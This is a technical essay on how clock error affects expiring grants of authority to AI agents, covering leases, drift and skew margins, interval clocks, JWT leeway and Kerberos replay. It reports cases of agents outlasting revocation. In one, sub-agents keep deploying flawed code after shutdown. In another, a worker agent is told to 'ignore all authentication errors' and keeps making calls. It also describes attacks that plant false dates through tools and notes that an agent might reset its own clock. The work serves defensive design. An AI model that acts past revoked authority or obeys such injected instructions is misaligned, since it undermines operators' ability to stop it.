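# Trustworthy time for AI agents whose authority expires

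## What an expiry time requires of a clock

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions, such as running a command or placing an order, and other software carries them out. An agent that works for a person or company needs permission, called a *grant*, which has a scope (what the agent may do) and an end. The *grantor* is the person or system that gives the grant and can renew it. The *holder* is the agent or process that acts under it. The *verifier* is the service, such as a bank's payment system, that receives the agent's request and decides whether the grant is still valid. A *lease* is a grant that ends after a fixed time unless the grantor renews it.

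*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed leases for file servers. A workstation would keep a copy of a file with a lease of, say, ten seconds, during which the server would let nobody change the original without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashed or the network failed, the server could simply wait for the lease to run out and then allow the change. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) uses leases to grant an agent any privilege beyond its baseline. The longest permitted lease is a constant divided by a weight for that privilege, so with a constant of 60 minutes, an agent may hold a read privilege for 60 minutes and a write privilege for 20. When the lease ends, the issuer withdraws the privilege whether or not the agent cooperates. OpenAI similarly requires an agent's scope to carry a shutdown timer.

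### Why a grant should end by itself

The alternative to an expiry time is a message that withdraws the grant, which needs someone to send it and a working path to everyone who must receive it. Either can be missing. Bucci's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* sorts the person behind a grant into five states: normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive and permanently incapacitated. That person can be counted on to notice a problem and stop the agent only in the normal state. Until a withdrawal arrives, the agent keeps acting under the last valid grant.

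A grantor who is present and alert may still fail to stop everything. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, describes a coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents to patch a company's software, each with its own access token good for one hour. The assistant begins to produce patches with security flaws, and the operator shuts it down. The sub-agents keep committing and deploying code, because their tokens are still valid and nothing has told the services that accept them otherwise. What finally stops them is the expiry of the tokens, up to an hour late. So expiry works here as the backstop it should be, and the example also shows its price, since the length of the lease is the length of time for which unwanted authority can survive. (Deochake's own remedy, credentials that work only while regular signals from the parent agent keep arriving, cuts that time to under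 a minute.)

An end time is also a guess about when the reason for the grant will be over. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token may outlive the task or expire halfway through it. Bucci treats a finite duration as a practical limit on how long somebody can use a stale grant, not as a replacement for the duty to end authority when its justification ends. That seems right, so even a perfect clock could not ensure that a grant ends when it should.

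### A purchasing agent at 16:58:30

Suppose a purchasing agent may spend from a company account until 17:00:00 UTC (Coordinated Universal Time, the worldwide reference for civil time). The manager who granted this authority is on leave. The agent's clock reads 16:58:30.

If a manager sets an agent's authority to expire at 17:00:00 and a clock reads 16:58:30, the agent appears to have ninety seconds left. The expiry time is exact because the manager chose it, but the clock reading is a measurement and can be wrong. Every expiry check compares a stated end with a clock's reading of the current time, so its result can be no more accurate than that reading.

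### Clocks and their errors

Computers keep separate clocks for telling the time and for measuring how much time has passed. A *wall clock* gives the date and time of day, and people and programs with sufficient privileges can set it forward or back. A *monotonic clock* is a counter on one machine that only runs forward. It measures elapsed time but does not give the date.

The Linux manual's *clock_getres(2)* page gives sample readings of the wall clock and the monotonic clock, taken on one machine at the same moment. The wall clock read 1,585,985,459 seconds since the start of 1970, which is 07:30:59 UTC on 4 April 2020. The monotonic clock read 14 hours and 33 minutes, while a third clock, which counts all the time since the machine started, read 20 hours and 11 minutes. The machine had spent the difference, more than five and a half hours, suspended, as a laptop is when its lid is shut.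 Linux's standard monotonic clock doesn't count suspended time, so a program that timed a lease with it would have let the lease run five and a half hours too long. The third clock avoids this error, but a programmer has to choose it.

Four further terms describe how a clock goes wrong.

- *Offset* is how far a clock is from true time at a given moment, or reading minus truth. If the purchasing agent's clock reads 16:58:30 when the true time is 16:58:32, its offset is −2 seconds.
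- *Drift* is how fast a clock gains or loses time, in parts per million (ppm). According to *Clock Quality*, a page of documentation on computer timekeeping, 12 ppm comes to roughly one second a day and 500 ppm to about 43 seconds a day. Temperature matters: a typical quartz crystal shifts by about 1 ppm for each degree Celsius.
- *Skew* is the difference between two clocks at the same moment. With the agent's clock 2 seconds behind and the bank's 1 second ahead, the skew is 3 seconds, which is more than either clock's own error.
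- An *error bound* is the largest offset that a clock is assumed to have. It is an assumption about the clock, and the clock can break it.

The internet standards use "skew" and "drift" in different senses from those defined above. Laird (2012) explains in *Clock Synchronization Terminology* that the standards call an error in a clock's rate "skew" and reserve "drift" for a slow change in that rate. The definitions above follow normal English, in which, as Laird notes, two clocks that run at different rates drift apart.

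Offset and drift fit together in a short formula. Mills, Martin and colleagues (2010), in *Network Time Protocol Version 4*, the standard by which computers commonly correct their clocks over a network, give a version with two extra terms, one for the ageing of the oscillator and one for random error. Without those it reads:

offset now = offset at the last correction + drift × time since the last correction

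A clock that was 0.2 seconds behind at its last correction and loses 50 ppm will be 0.2 + 1.44 = 1.64 seconds behind eight hours (28,800 seconds) later.

Clock drift matters very little to the purchasing agent if its machine corrects its clock regularly. Mills and colleagues put typical machines on a fast local network within a few hundred microseconds of true time, and within a few tens of milliseconds even when they check only every 36 hours. Drift alone would take about three months to use up ninety seconds on an uncorrected 12 ppm clock, and two days on a 500 ppm clock. When a clock is wrong by minutes or hours, drift is a less likely cause than somebody setting it wrongly, the machine sleeping or coming back from an old saved state, or the machine accepting a false time from the network.

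### An end given as a date or as a duration

A grantor can write the end of a grant as a fixed time ("until 17:00:00 UTC") or as a duration ("for 60 minutes"). To enforce a fixed time, the machine that checks it needs a wall clock with a small offset from UTC. A duration requires a counter that runs at about the right rate and an agreed moment to start counting.

The second demand is much easier to meet. Gray and Cheriton make it their minimum condition. If the server sends the term of a lease as a duration, the clocks need only a known limit on their drift and need not agree on the time of day. A poor clock that drifts by 500 ppm errs by 1.8 seconds over a 60-minute lease. If the same clock has to supply the date after a month without correction, it is off by more than twenty minutes. A duration is also safe from anyone who resets the wall clock. On Linux, a reset affects timers set for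 a particular date but not timers set for an interval.

Durations also have weaknesses. A grant takes time to travel, so a holder that starts counting on receipt starts late. Linux's monotonic clock counts from the moment the machine started, so a reading from before a restart can't be compared with one from after it. An outside service with no record of when the count began can't tell when "60 minutes" ends. This may be why the tokens that agents present to such services usually carry dates. Davis notes in *Time as an Attack Surface*, a paper from the security firm NCC Group, that tokens in the common login standards include the times at which they were issued, become valid and expire. A system can use both durations and dates, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* does. Its leases are durations, and any new credential that the agent obtains under a lease must expire no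 later than the lease.

The purchasing agent's grant ends at a date, so everything turns on a wall clock. There is more than one candidate.

### Where the comparison takes place

The service that receives the request can check the expiry time itself. The bank's payment system, for example, can compare 17:00:00 with its own system clock, which its operators normally keep correct over the network. The main advantage of checking there is that the agent doesn't control that clock. The check also needs little communication. In Deochake's scheme, the verifier uses a stored public key and its local clock without contacting any central authority, though the guarantee holds only if the skew between the machines stays within a limit. A verifier loses the main advantage if it takes the time from the request itself, because, as Davis warns, a compromised client can lie about it.

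The software that runs the agent, called the harness, passes text to the model and carries out the actions the model picks. It can therefore refuse an action before any request leaves the machine, including actions that no outside verifier would see, such as deleting a local file. It gets the time from the wall clock and monotonic clock of the computer it runs on. Often that computer is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that takes its time from the physical host or from other software. A virtual machine that resumes from a saved state may have a stale clock. If it was suspended at 16:58:30 and resumed at 18:00, its clock could still read 16:58:30. Klocker (2026), *sync guest time on resume and snapshot of saved state*, a proposed change to the Proxmox virtualisation software, addresses this problem by adding an option to correct the clock from the host when the machine resumes.

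A language model can read "until 17:00:00 UTC" in its instructions and judge whether that moment has passed, but it has no clock to judge by. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) states that the date reaches an agent as text, either in the standing instructions at the start of a session or in a tool result, and that anyone who can write to those places can set the date the agent sees.

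Li and colleagues tested whether a false date could mislead three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all running the same model. They planted the date in a note and set tasks that depended on it: renewing a certificate and obeying a ban on releasing code before a certain day. The note changed no decision in any of 30 runs, because each agent ran a command to read the computer's clock. When a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. In 15 control runs, the tool returned the true time and the agents used the correct date, which confirms that they were relying on the tool. With five runs for each set-up, these results can't rule out exceptions, but they narrow the danger from any text to the output of tools. However, the model's habit of checking the clock protected the agents from the note, and the software doesn't enforce that habit. An agent that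 cannot run commands has no second source to check against. Li and colleagues conclude that the harness should supply the time through a channel that the model cannot override, and that time-dependent checks belong outside the model.

### Overrun and false expiry

A wrong clock produces one of two errors. *Overrun* is the period in which an agent still acts, or a verifier still accepts it, after its authority has ended. *False expiry* is treating authority as ended while it is still valid. When the end is given as a date, a clock behind true time causes overrun, because the end still seems to lie ahead, and a clock ahead of true time causes false expiry. Davis describes how an attacker can cause both, by setting a verifier's clock back so that expired credentials work again, or forward so that valid sessions end early. When authority is given for a duration, the error depends on the clock's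 rate instead of its offset. A slow counter lets the lease run too long, and a fast one cuts it short.

When the grantor and the holder each time a lease on their own clock, Gray and Cheriton found that a fast clock on the grantor's server is also dangerous. The server treats the lease as expired and gives the right to someone else, while the first holder, whose clock is correct, continues to use it. Suppose the company's budget system gives the unspent money to a second agent when the system's clock reaches 17:00:00. If that clock is three minutes fast, both agents may be spending the same money for three minutes. In such a case, the skew between the two clocks matters more than the offset of either.

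Gray and Cheriton treat false expiry as a small matter because a client that treats its lease as over too soon simply requests another, which adds some network traffic. That is reasonable for a file server that answers in milliseconds, but less so for the purchasing agent, whose manager is on leave and can't renew anything, so a false expiry may last until the manager returns. False expiry can also weaken security indirectly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that people who face too many reauthorization requests grow tired and grant broad standing approvals, which expiry times were supposed to prevent.

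Suppose the purchasing agent's authority expires at 17:00:00 and its clock reads 16:58:30. If the clock is two minutes behind, the true time is 17:00:30 and a payment now would be an overrun. If the clock is two minutes ahead, the true time is 16:56:30, and an agent that stopped when its clock reached 17:00:00 would lose two minutes of valid authority.

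## How much safety margin a lease needs against clock error

A holder that cannot tell whether its clock is ahead or behind can still avoid overrunning its lease by stopping early. How early depends on how wrong the clocks may be. If the grantor plans to give the same authority to someone else, it also needs a margin and has to wait a little after the lease ends.

### One grant, step by step

Suppose a company's budget server lets one agent at a time spend from an account, for 600 seconds per lease. Adapted from Gray and Cheriton's scheme for file servers, a single grant goes like this:

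1. The agent's harness sends a request and notes the reading of its own monotonic clock.
2. The server receives the request, starts to count 600 seconds on its own clock, and replies that the agent has a lease of 600 seconds.
3. The harness receives the reply and lets the agent spend until the harness's own count runs out.
4. The server refuses everyone else until its count reaches 600.

The scheme is safe as long as the harness's count ends no later than the server's. Message delay can break this condition even when both clocks are perfect, because a harness that starts counting when the reply arrives finishes after the server. Gray and Cheriton therefore subtract from the lease length an estimate of the delay (one trip across the network, plus processing at both ends) and an allowance for clock disagreement. They point out that a lease so short that nothing is left after the subtraction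 is worse than no lease, because the server makes everyone else wait while the holder can't use it.

An estimate of network delay can be too low, so it is safer for the holder to count from when it sent the request. The server can't start counting until the request arrives, so the holder's count always starts first, however slow the network is. The holder loses one round trip of usable time, usually milliseconds. *Nerio* (van Renesse, Schneider and Gehrke, 2011), a family of protocols for choosing a leader among servers, uses this rule and also includes in each request the holder's clock reading when it was sent. The reply returns that reading, so the holder can discard a late answer to a request it has given up on. Otherwise the holder might count from its second request while the server had been counting since the first.

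A grantor can also crash and lose its record of who holds what. Gray and Cheriton's simplest remedy is for the server to save the longest term it has granted and wait that long after a restart. The budget server would wait ten minutes. A server that grants 30-day leases would have to wait a month, so it should write each lease to disk instead.

### The margin for a duration

Let ρ (rho) be the largest fraction by which a clock's rate may be wrong, so 200 parts per million is ρ = 0.0002. In one true second, the clock counts between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ seconds. Let L be the lease term as measured on the grantor's clock.

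The dangerous combination is a fast grantor and a slow holder. A grantor's clock that runs fast by ρ counts L seconds in only L/(1 + ρ) true seconds. During that time, a holder's clock that runs slow by ρ counts (1 − ρ) seconds for each true second. The holder must therefore stop when its own count reaches

L(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

which for small ρ is very close to L(1 − 2ρ). The holder gives up the drift twice over, once for each clock. Van Renesse and colleagues reach the same ratio from a different starting point. They pick a true period δ and have the holder count (1 − ρ)δ and the grantor (1 + ρ)δ, so that the holder always finishes within δ and the grantor never before it. Trencséni (2026), in *PaxosLease Revisited*, states the rule as an inequality and proved the arithmetic with a mechanical proof checker.

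With a 600-second lease and clocks accurate to within 200 ppm, the holder stops 0.24 seconds early. With a 30-day lease, it stops about 104 seconds early if the clocks are accurate to within 20 ppm, and about 43 minutes early if they may be off by 500 ppm.

According to van Renesse and colleagues, manufacturers typically specify a ρ between 0.1 and 10 ppm, provided that the temperature inside the computer is stable. Google assumed 200 ppm for the clocks in its data centres, as described below. For short leases there is little reason to choose a small ρ, since even 2,000 ppm, ten times Google's figure, takes only 2.4 seconds off a ten-minute lease.

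The budget server could also split a month of authority into short leases by granting 600 seconds and renewing 4,320 times. Each renewal restarts both counts, so drift does not build up and the margin stays at 0.24 seconds. The holder only has to request renewal at least one round trip before the lease ends. Renewals add traffic, but even short leases can keep it low. In Gray and Cheriton's file system, a term of just 10 seconds cut consistency traffic to a tenth of what it was when every read required a check.

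### The margin for an end date

Let the grant end at a date E, and let ε (epsilon) be the error bound for both clocks. When a clock reads C, the true time lies between C − ε and C + ε. The holder must stop when its clock reads E − ε, because the true time could already be E. The grantor must wait until its own clock reads E + ε before giving the authority to someone else, since only then is the true time certain to have reached E.

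The purchasing agent, whose authority ends at 17:00:00, must stop when its clock reads 16:59:59.95 if the clock's error is at most 50 milliseconds. If the clock could be off by as much as two minutes, the agent must stop when it reads 16:58:00.

Nobody can use the authority between the time the holder stops using it and the time the grantor can give it to someone else. If both clocks are correct, this idle time is 2ε. If the holder's clock is ahead by ε and the grantor's is behind by ε, it is 4ε, or eight minutes if ε is two minutes. When nobody is waiting to take over, only the holder's margin is needed.

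Van Renesse and colleagues also give a version for dates that puts the whole margin on the grantor's side. They assume that no two clocks ever differ by more than a fixed maximum skew. The holder stops when its own clock shows the end time, and the grantor waits past that time by the maximum skew. This prevents two holders at once, which is all that choosing a leader requires, but it does not prevent overrun. If both clocks are two minutes behind, the skew between them is zero and the agent still spends until 17:02. When authority has to end at a particular time of day, the holder needs its own margin of ε.

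The same paper compares the two kinds of lease. With a duration, a request that gets stuck in the network makes the grantor start its count late, so the grantor may lock everyone else out long after the holder has stopped. An expiry date limits that delay. The paper nevertheless treats a bound on drift (ρ) as a safer assumption than a bound on skew (ε). Drift is a property of the hardware, and the manufacturer publishes a figure for it. A bound on skew depends on clock synchronisation, which needs bounded network delays. On an ordinary network, the usual protocol gives a bound that holds only with some unspecified probability. The bound also depends on nobody having falsified the time that the machines receive. Virtual machines weaken the case for drift somewhat, because moving one to another host can make its clock jump, which breaks both assumptions.

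### Clocks that report an interval

So far ε has been a number picked in advance, but a clock can instead report its current uncertainty. *Spanner* (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2012) describes the best-known example, TrueTime, which was built for Google's worldwide database. A program that requests the time from TrueTime gets two values, *earliest* and *latest*, and the true time is guaranteed to lie between them. The program can also check whether a moment has definitely passed ("after") or definitely not arrived ("before").

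A lease needs answers to these two questions. The holder acts only while "before E" is true, and the grantor reassigns the authority only once "after E" is true. While both are false, nobody acts. This is equivalent to the holder stopping at E − ε and the grantor waiting until E + ε, using the current value of ε.

Every 30 seconds, each of Google's machines consults several time servers, most with GPS receivers and some with atomic clocks, and rejects those whose answers don't fit with the rest. Just after this, ε is about 1 millisecond. The machine then adds 200 microseconds to ε for every second that passes, which is the 200 ppm mentioned above, so ε reaches 7 milliseconds after 30 seconds. If a machine lost contact with the time servers for a whole day, ε would grow by about 17 seconds, and a holder on that machine would stop about 17 seconds earlier even if nobody had noticed the fault.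 An ordinary clock that lost contact would still give a single reading, with no indication that its error might have grown.

The guarantee holds only if clocks drift by no more than 200 ppm. If a clock drifts faster, the true time can fall outside the interval. Google removes machines with such clocks, which seem to be rare. Lecture slides on Spanner from Princeton report that in a year of data, bad processors were six times as likely as bad clocks.

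TrueTime was for Google's own systems, but Amazon has offered interval clocks to its cloud customers since 2023, according to *LeaseGuard* (Davis, Demirbas and Deng, 2025). (This Davis, of MongoDB, is not the NCC Group author.) The Amazon servers tested in that paper had an average error below 50 microseconds. Clock error barely affects the margin if an agent's harness runs on such a server, but a harness on somebody's laptop has no assurance of such a small error.

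### What plain timers can and cannot do

LeaseGuard is a lease scheme for Raft, a method by which a group of database servers keep identical logs of changes under an elected leader. A leader with a lease can answer a read by itself. Without one, it has to ask a majority of the servers each time whether it is still the leader. The lease in LeaseGuard is simply the newest log entry that a majority has stored. The leader stamps each entry with the interval its clock reported, and the lease lasts for a fixed time Δ. Another server may treat the lease as over when

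latest time on the entry + Δ < earliest time now

This adds the errors of both clocks to Δ. If each is 50 microseconds, the total is a tenth of a millisecond.

Most of LeaseGuard also works with plain timers. Each server starts a timer when it creates or receives an entry. The leader relies on its lease until its timer shows Δ − ε, and a successor waits until its own timer shows Δ + ε. Here ε is now the most a timer can gain or lose while counting Δ. The leader's timer starts before any other server can have the entry, so this is the same as the duration rule.

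Plain timers fail when a third party has to judge whether a lease has expired. After an election, a new leader in LeaseGuard can answer most reads immediately (99% in the paper's test) by using the rest of its predecessor's lease. Under older schemes, all reads wait for that lease to end. Suppose server B replaces leader A, C soon replaces B, and a network fault hides C's election from B. B and C have each been timing A's lease from when they received A's last entry, which happened at different moments. If C's timer runs out first, C starts accepting changes while B, whose timer is still running, keeps answering reads from old data. Stamping the entry with a time interval prevents this, because B and C then judge the lease by the same stamp. But if a clock's stated interval is wrong, two servers can again act as leader at once.

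The same difficulty would arise when an agent passes the rest of its lease to a sub-agent. A parent with 300 seconds left might send "you have 300 seconds". If the message takes five seconds, the sub-agent stops five seconds late, and each further hand-over adds its own delay. The parent has to send either a date, which requires good wall clocks all round, or a shorter duration that allows for the slowest delivery. Trencséni found the second method in two older databases, whose servers told each other how much of a lease was left. The receiving server took off 500 milliseconds for delivery, and nothing in either system ensured that delivery was that fast. (Those servers used the figure only as a hint, so little depended on it.)

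### Renewals that the grantor sends

A holder can count its lease from the time of its request only if it makes one. In *Bodega* (Hu, Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2025), the grantor sends renewals unprompted, attached to heartbeats that go out every 120 milliseconds. A renewal delayed in the network might arrive after the grantor had treated the lease as expired. If the holder then started counting from the renewal's arrival, two holders could be acting at once.

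Bodega, a protocol for replicated databases, prevents this with a *guard* phase before the first renewal. The guard and the lease each last 2.5 seconds by default, plus a small allowance for how far two clocks can drift apart in that time.

1. The grantor sends a guard message. On receiving it, the holder opens a window of 2.5 seconds, less the allowance, and replies.
2. When the reply arrives, the grantor sends the first renewal and prepares to wait for the guard plus the lease plus the allowance, a little over 5 seconds in all.
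3. The holder accepts the first renewal only if its window is still open. It then counts 2.5 seconds, less the allowance.
4. If the grantor hears that the renewal arrived, it cuts its wait to 2.5 seconds plus the allowance. If it hears nothing, it keeps to the longer wait.

The guard limits how late the first renewal can take effect, and so how late the lease can end. After that, the holder accepts a renewal only while the previous lease is still running, so an old message can't renew an expired lease. An AI agent whose authority depends on heartbeats from its grantor needs similar protection. Otherwise, a heartbeat that sat in a queue for an hour could renew authority that the grantor had already stopped supporting.

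Hu and colleagues also measured how long it takes to wait for a lease to expire. They crashed one server in a group of five spread across the United States. The others took about 1.1 seconds to notice, then had to wait 2.6 seconds for the crashed server's lease to run out before writes could continue. When all the servers were running and could confirm that they had given up their leases, a planned change took about 75 milliseconds. The margins matter only when the lease holder does not answer, which may well happen with a runaway agent.

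### Clocks that jump

The formula with ρ assumes a clock that runs steadily but slightly too fast or too slow. A wall clock can also jump. If a harness times a ten-minute lease by its wall clock and somebody sets that clock back an hour during the lease, the lease lasts 70 minutes. A margin calculated from any plausible value of ρ would be too small to cover the extra hour.

Trencséni works out which jumps are dangerous for which party. The table also covers clocks that run at the wrong rate.

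| Whose clock | Set back, or running slow | Set forward, or running fast |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Unsafe: the holder acts after the end | Safe: the holder stops early |
| Grantor | Safe: others wait longer than necessary | Unsafe: the grantor gives the authority away too soon |

"Safe" here means only that two holders never act at once. A holder whose clock jumps forward still suffers a false expiry.

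The table comes from Trencséni's re-examination of *PaxosLease* (Trencseni, Gazso and Reinhardt, 2012), a protocol in which a majority of servers grant a lease together. Each server times the lease on its own clock, and the clocks don't need to agree on the time. Two open-source databases, Keyspace and ScalienDB, used the protocol. Fourteen years after the original paper, Trencséni checked the protocol with a program that works through every possible order of events in small configurations, and compared the source code of both databases with the result.

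Both databases timed every lease by the wall clock, although the protocol needs only elapsed time and the operating systems offered monotonic clocks. Keyspace used the wall clock without correction, so it was exposed to jumps in both directions. ScalienDB had a background task that checked the clock every 5 milliseconds and undid any backward jump. This protected lease holders, but the task did not correct forward jumps, which are the dangerous ones for a grantor. ScalienDB's Windows version contained code to measure elapsed time properly, but that code never ran because an earlier line in the same function always returned first.

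The protocol itself had a fault in when the holder's count starts. A holder in PaxosLease first asks whether the lease is free and then, in a second round, asks for it. The 2012 pseudocode starts the count between the two rounds. If the holder pauses after receiving its first answers, and the grantors crash, lose their memory and restart in the meantime, the holder can resume and start a fresh count based on answers that are no longer valid. The checking program found a sequence in which this produces two holders, even though every grantor had waited the full time after its restart, no message was lost and no clock was wrong. Starting the count when the first request goes out prevents that sequence, as does forbidding a grantor to replace another holder's live lease, which the original protocol allowed.

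Trencséni did not run these failures on the databases themselves, whose last versions date from 2011 and 2013. But the mistakes also occur in current software. Davis and colleagues list lease bugs that were still unfixed when they wrote, in two widely used implementations of Raft, HashiCorp's (reported in 2016) and etcd's (reported in 2024, and caused by miscalculated timeouts).

### From the check to the effect

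Trencséni also found a bug in two lines of code that both databases ran before a holder started to use a lease. The program read the clock to make sure that the lease had not expired. It then read the clock again, subtracted the second reading from the expiry time, and required at least 500 milliseconds to be left. If the lease expired between the two readings, the result was negative. The program stored it as an unsigned integer, which cannot be negative, so it wrapped around to a huge positive number and the check passed. The fix is to read the clock once and compare that reading with the expiry time before subtracting.

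A single clock reading still leaves a gap between the reading and the holder's next action. This gap is short in most software but may be longer in an AI agent. Suppose the harness checks the lease and calls the model, the model generates text for a minute, and the harness then sends the payment specified in the text. Even if the clock was perfect and the check was correct, the payment may go out after the authority has ended.

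If the delay from check to effect never exceeds D, the holder can add D to its margin. The last safe check then comes at L(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) − D for a duration and at E − ε − D for a date. With a ten-minute lease, clocks accurate to 200 ppm and a minute of generation, the last safe check comes at 539.76 seconds. The minute of generation takes 250 times as much from the lease as the clock error does. If the purchasing agent checks its clock at 16:58:30 and the payment takes effect one minute later, the payment falls before 17:00:00 as long as the clock is less than 30 seconds behind.

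What counts as the effect depends on the grant. A payment happens at roughly one moment, but a command that an agent starts at 16:59 may run for an hour. If the grant limits only when work may *start*, the running time doesn't matter, but if everything must be finished by 17:00, D has to include the longest run. A grantor should say which limit applies.

The harness can avoid much of the delay by checking the lease after the model has written out the payment, immediately before sending it. D then shrinks from a minute to the time that sending and processing take. The leader in van Renesse and colleagues' design likewise prepares an order, compares its clock with the end of its lease, and discards the order if the lease has run out.

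No choice of D is enough if the delay has no upper limit. A process can pause at any point, for example when somebody closes the laptop, its virtual machine moves to another host, or the computer runs short of memory. However large D is, a longer pause right after the last check defeats it, because the process resumes at the next instruction as though no time had passed. Adding a second check doesn't solve this, because the process can also pause after that one. Trencséni notes the same limitation in the corrected protocol, where a suspended holder can wake after its lease has expired and go on acting as owner.

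A timer inside the same process doesn't solve the problem, because a pause stops the timer too. Keyspace and ScalienDB had a two-second timer meant to abandon stale attempts to get a lease. After a pause at the wrong moment, the program could process waiting messages before it handled the overdue timer, and the checking program again found two lease holders at once.

The network adds further delay after the request leaves the machine, and the holder can neither shorten it nor measure it in advance. Van Renesse and colleagues assume no limit on this delay, so their leader may have lost its position by the time its order arrives. They therefore tag each order so that recipients can tell which of two came first. The purchasing agent's payment can also sit in a queue until after 17:00:00, however carefully the harness checked. If the bank's payment system makes a check when the payment takes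 effect, that check comes after any pause in the agent or the network.

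## Checking expiry at the service that receives the request

A check at the bank's payment system also uses a clock that the agent doesn't control. The clock on the agent's own machine is less secure, because many agents have broad rights to install software and change settings there, which may include changing the clock. If an agent does change it, any check that reads that clock will use the wrong time. This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to extend its authority. For example, it might set the clock back to reproduce a bug and never restore it. An agent can also ignore the date altogether because it is confused or has been manipulated by something it read.

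Deochake tested an agent of this last kind. After the operator revoked a worker agent's parent, the worker received an instruction to ignore all authentication errors and keep making tool calls. The worker made 20 more calls when the only safeguard was a filter on prompts and outputs. When every call needed a current credential, all ten of its attempts failed. The test covered one scenario with one small model (GPT-4o-mini), but the choice of model probably matters little here, because a service that refuses lapsed credentials does so whatever the agent has read.

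Concern about clocks under the holder's control predates AI agents. Kerberos, a network login system developed at MIT, issues tickets with an expiry time, and its servers refuse ticket requests from any machine whose clock differs too much from their own. According to MIT's *Clock Skew*, a page of the Kerberos manual, this is meant to prevent intruders from resetting their clocks to keep using expired tickets. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), a draft proposed to the internet's standards body, goes further. It forbids any use of the client's clock to validate a grant and relies on a separate timestamp authority for the time.

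A verifier that runs on the agent's own machine may read a clock that the agent can change. The verifier also has to check often enough. Bucci warns that systems tend to check authority when a session opens rather than at each action. If the bank checked the purchasing agent's grant only at login, at 16:59, and let the session run for an hour, the agent could spend until 17:59 even if every clock was correct.

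### A signed token with dates

The verifier must get the grant's end time from something the holder can't alter, usually a signed token. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defines the common format, a short list of fields with a digital signature. If anyone changes a field, the signature no longer matches. The "nbf" (not before) field gives the start of the token's validity, and the "exp" (expiration time) field gives the end.

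Suppose the purchasing agent's token has 16:00:00 as its start and 17:00:00 as its end. When a payment request arrives, the bank's system:

1. checks the signature with the grantor's public key,
2. reads its own wall clock,
3. refuses the request if the reading is earlier than 16:00:00,
4. refuses the request if the reading is 17:00:00 or later.

The result of the expiry check depends on the verifier's clock and the clock the grantor used to calculate the dates, not on the agent's clock.

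The standard makes the expiry field optional. In *Why does VerifyJWT return success*, a thread on Apigee's developer forum, a developer asks why a verifier accepted a token without that field, and the reply gives this as the reason. A verifier that checks expiry only when the field is present will accept such a token forever. The bank should therefore refuse any token without an expiry field. A token library whose documentation Materialize hosts does this by default.

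### How tolerance lengthens a grant

The standard also lets a verifier accept a token for a short time after its end, "usually no more than a few minutes", to account for clock skew. It calls this *leeway*. The library in Materialize's documentation allows 60 seconds by default, and the default limit on skew in Kerberos is 300 seconds. With a tolerance of τ (tau), the bank accepts a token while

start − τ ≤ clock reading < end + τ

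The tolerance is meant to prevent false expiry. If the bank's clock is four minutes fast, it reads 17:00 when the true time is 16:56, and without a tolerance the agent would lose four minutes. A five-minute tolerance prevents that, but the bank also applies it when its clock is correct, so the agent can then spend until 17:05. If the clock is four minutes slow, the agent can spend until 17:09. The largest possible overrun is the tolerance plus the clock's error bound. A holder that wants to be sure of stopping in time instead subtracts the error bound from the expiry time.

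A five-minute tolerance makes little difference to a 24-hour token and lengthens a one-hour token by about 8%, but it doubles the working life of a five-minute token. It also limits what a grantor gains from shorter tokens, since cutting the token from five minutes to one only reduces its working life from ten minutes to six. If the grantor issues a five-minute token at least five minutes before its start time, the tolerance applies at both ends and the token works for 15 minutes.

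A grantor can compensate by setting an earlier expiry time. If the bank accepts tokens for five minutes after they expire and its clock may be up to a minute slow, a token that must stop working by 17:00:00 needs an expiry time of 16:54:00. The grantor needs to know the bank's tolerance, because at a bank with no tolerance and a correct clock, the same token would stop working six minutes early. The verifier can also compensate by rejecting tokens early. The library in Materialize's documentation has a setting that rejects them a chosen number of seconds before they expire.

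Reducing the tolerance is simpler. Davis and Geer (1995) noted in *Kerberos Security With Clocks Adrift* that time services could keep clocks much closer together than five minutes. Kerberos needs a wide limit partly because it checks the clocks of ordinary users' machines. A token check only compares the grantor's dates with the verifier's clock. The grantor and verifier are normally on well-run servers, so a tolerance of a few seconds would usually be enough. An agent on a laptop with a poor clock doesn't need a larger tolerance, because the check doesn't use the agent's clock.

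### Timestamps on requests

Verifiers often also check when the sender made the request. Without this check, someone who records a valid payment request could send it again the next day. A Kerberos client therefore encrypts the current time into each credential it presents, and the server refuses any with an out-of-date timestamp.

The holder's clock does matter here. Davis and Geer note that a server can't distinguish a message from a slow clock from an old message that an attacker has sent again, so a wider tolerance gives attackers more time. To prevent replays within the five-minute tolerance, Kerberos servers keep a *replay cache*, a record of the timestamps they have recently received, and refuse any they have seen before. A server must keep each timestamp until it is too old to be accepted. If the server allows five minutes in both directions, a message dated five minutes ahead remains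 acceptable for ten minutes, so its timestamp must stay in the cache that long.

A client with a wrong clock can correct its readings instead of relying on the tolerance. In Davis and Geer's proposal, the client compares the creation time on its first ticket with its own clock, records the difference, and adds it to every later reading, so it never has to reset the clock. An agent's harness could do the same with the time in a verifier's reply. A draft specification from Sirraya Labs covers permissions that lapse unless the holder renews them. It has verifiers include their current time when they tell a holder to renew, so the holder can detect a wrong clock.

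### Messages from a fast clock

A sender with a slow clock mostly has its requests refused. A fast clock causes a less obvious problem, which Li Gong described in 1992 and *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols* (Abadi and Needham, 1994) summarises. If someone signs a request with a timestamp that is still in the future, an attacker who has a copy can send it when that time arrives. *Timestamps* (Raffo, 2005), a chapter of a thesis on network security, adds that the attacker can stop the original message from arriving, and that correcting the sender's clock does not prevent the attack.

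Suppose the purchasing agent's harness has a clock that is an hour fast:

- At 15:30, the harness signs a payment request and stamps it 16:30. An attacker on the network intercepts it.
- At 15:40, an administrator corrects the clock. The harness signs a new request for the same payment, and the bank pays.
- At 16:30, the attacker delivers the first request. The timestamp matches the bank's clock and the replay cache has no record of it, so the bank pays again.

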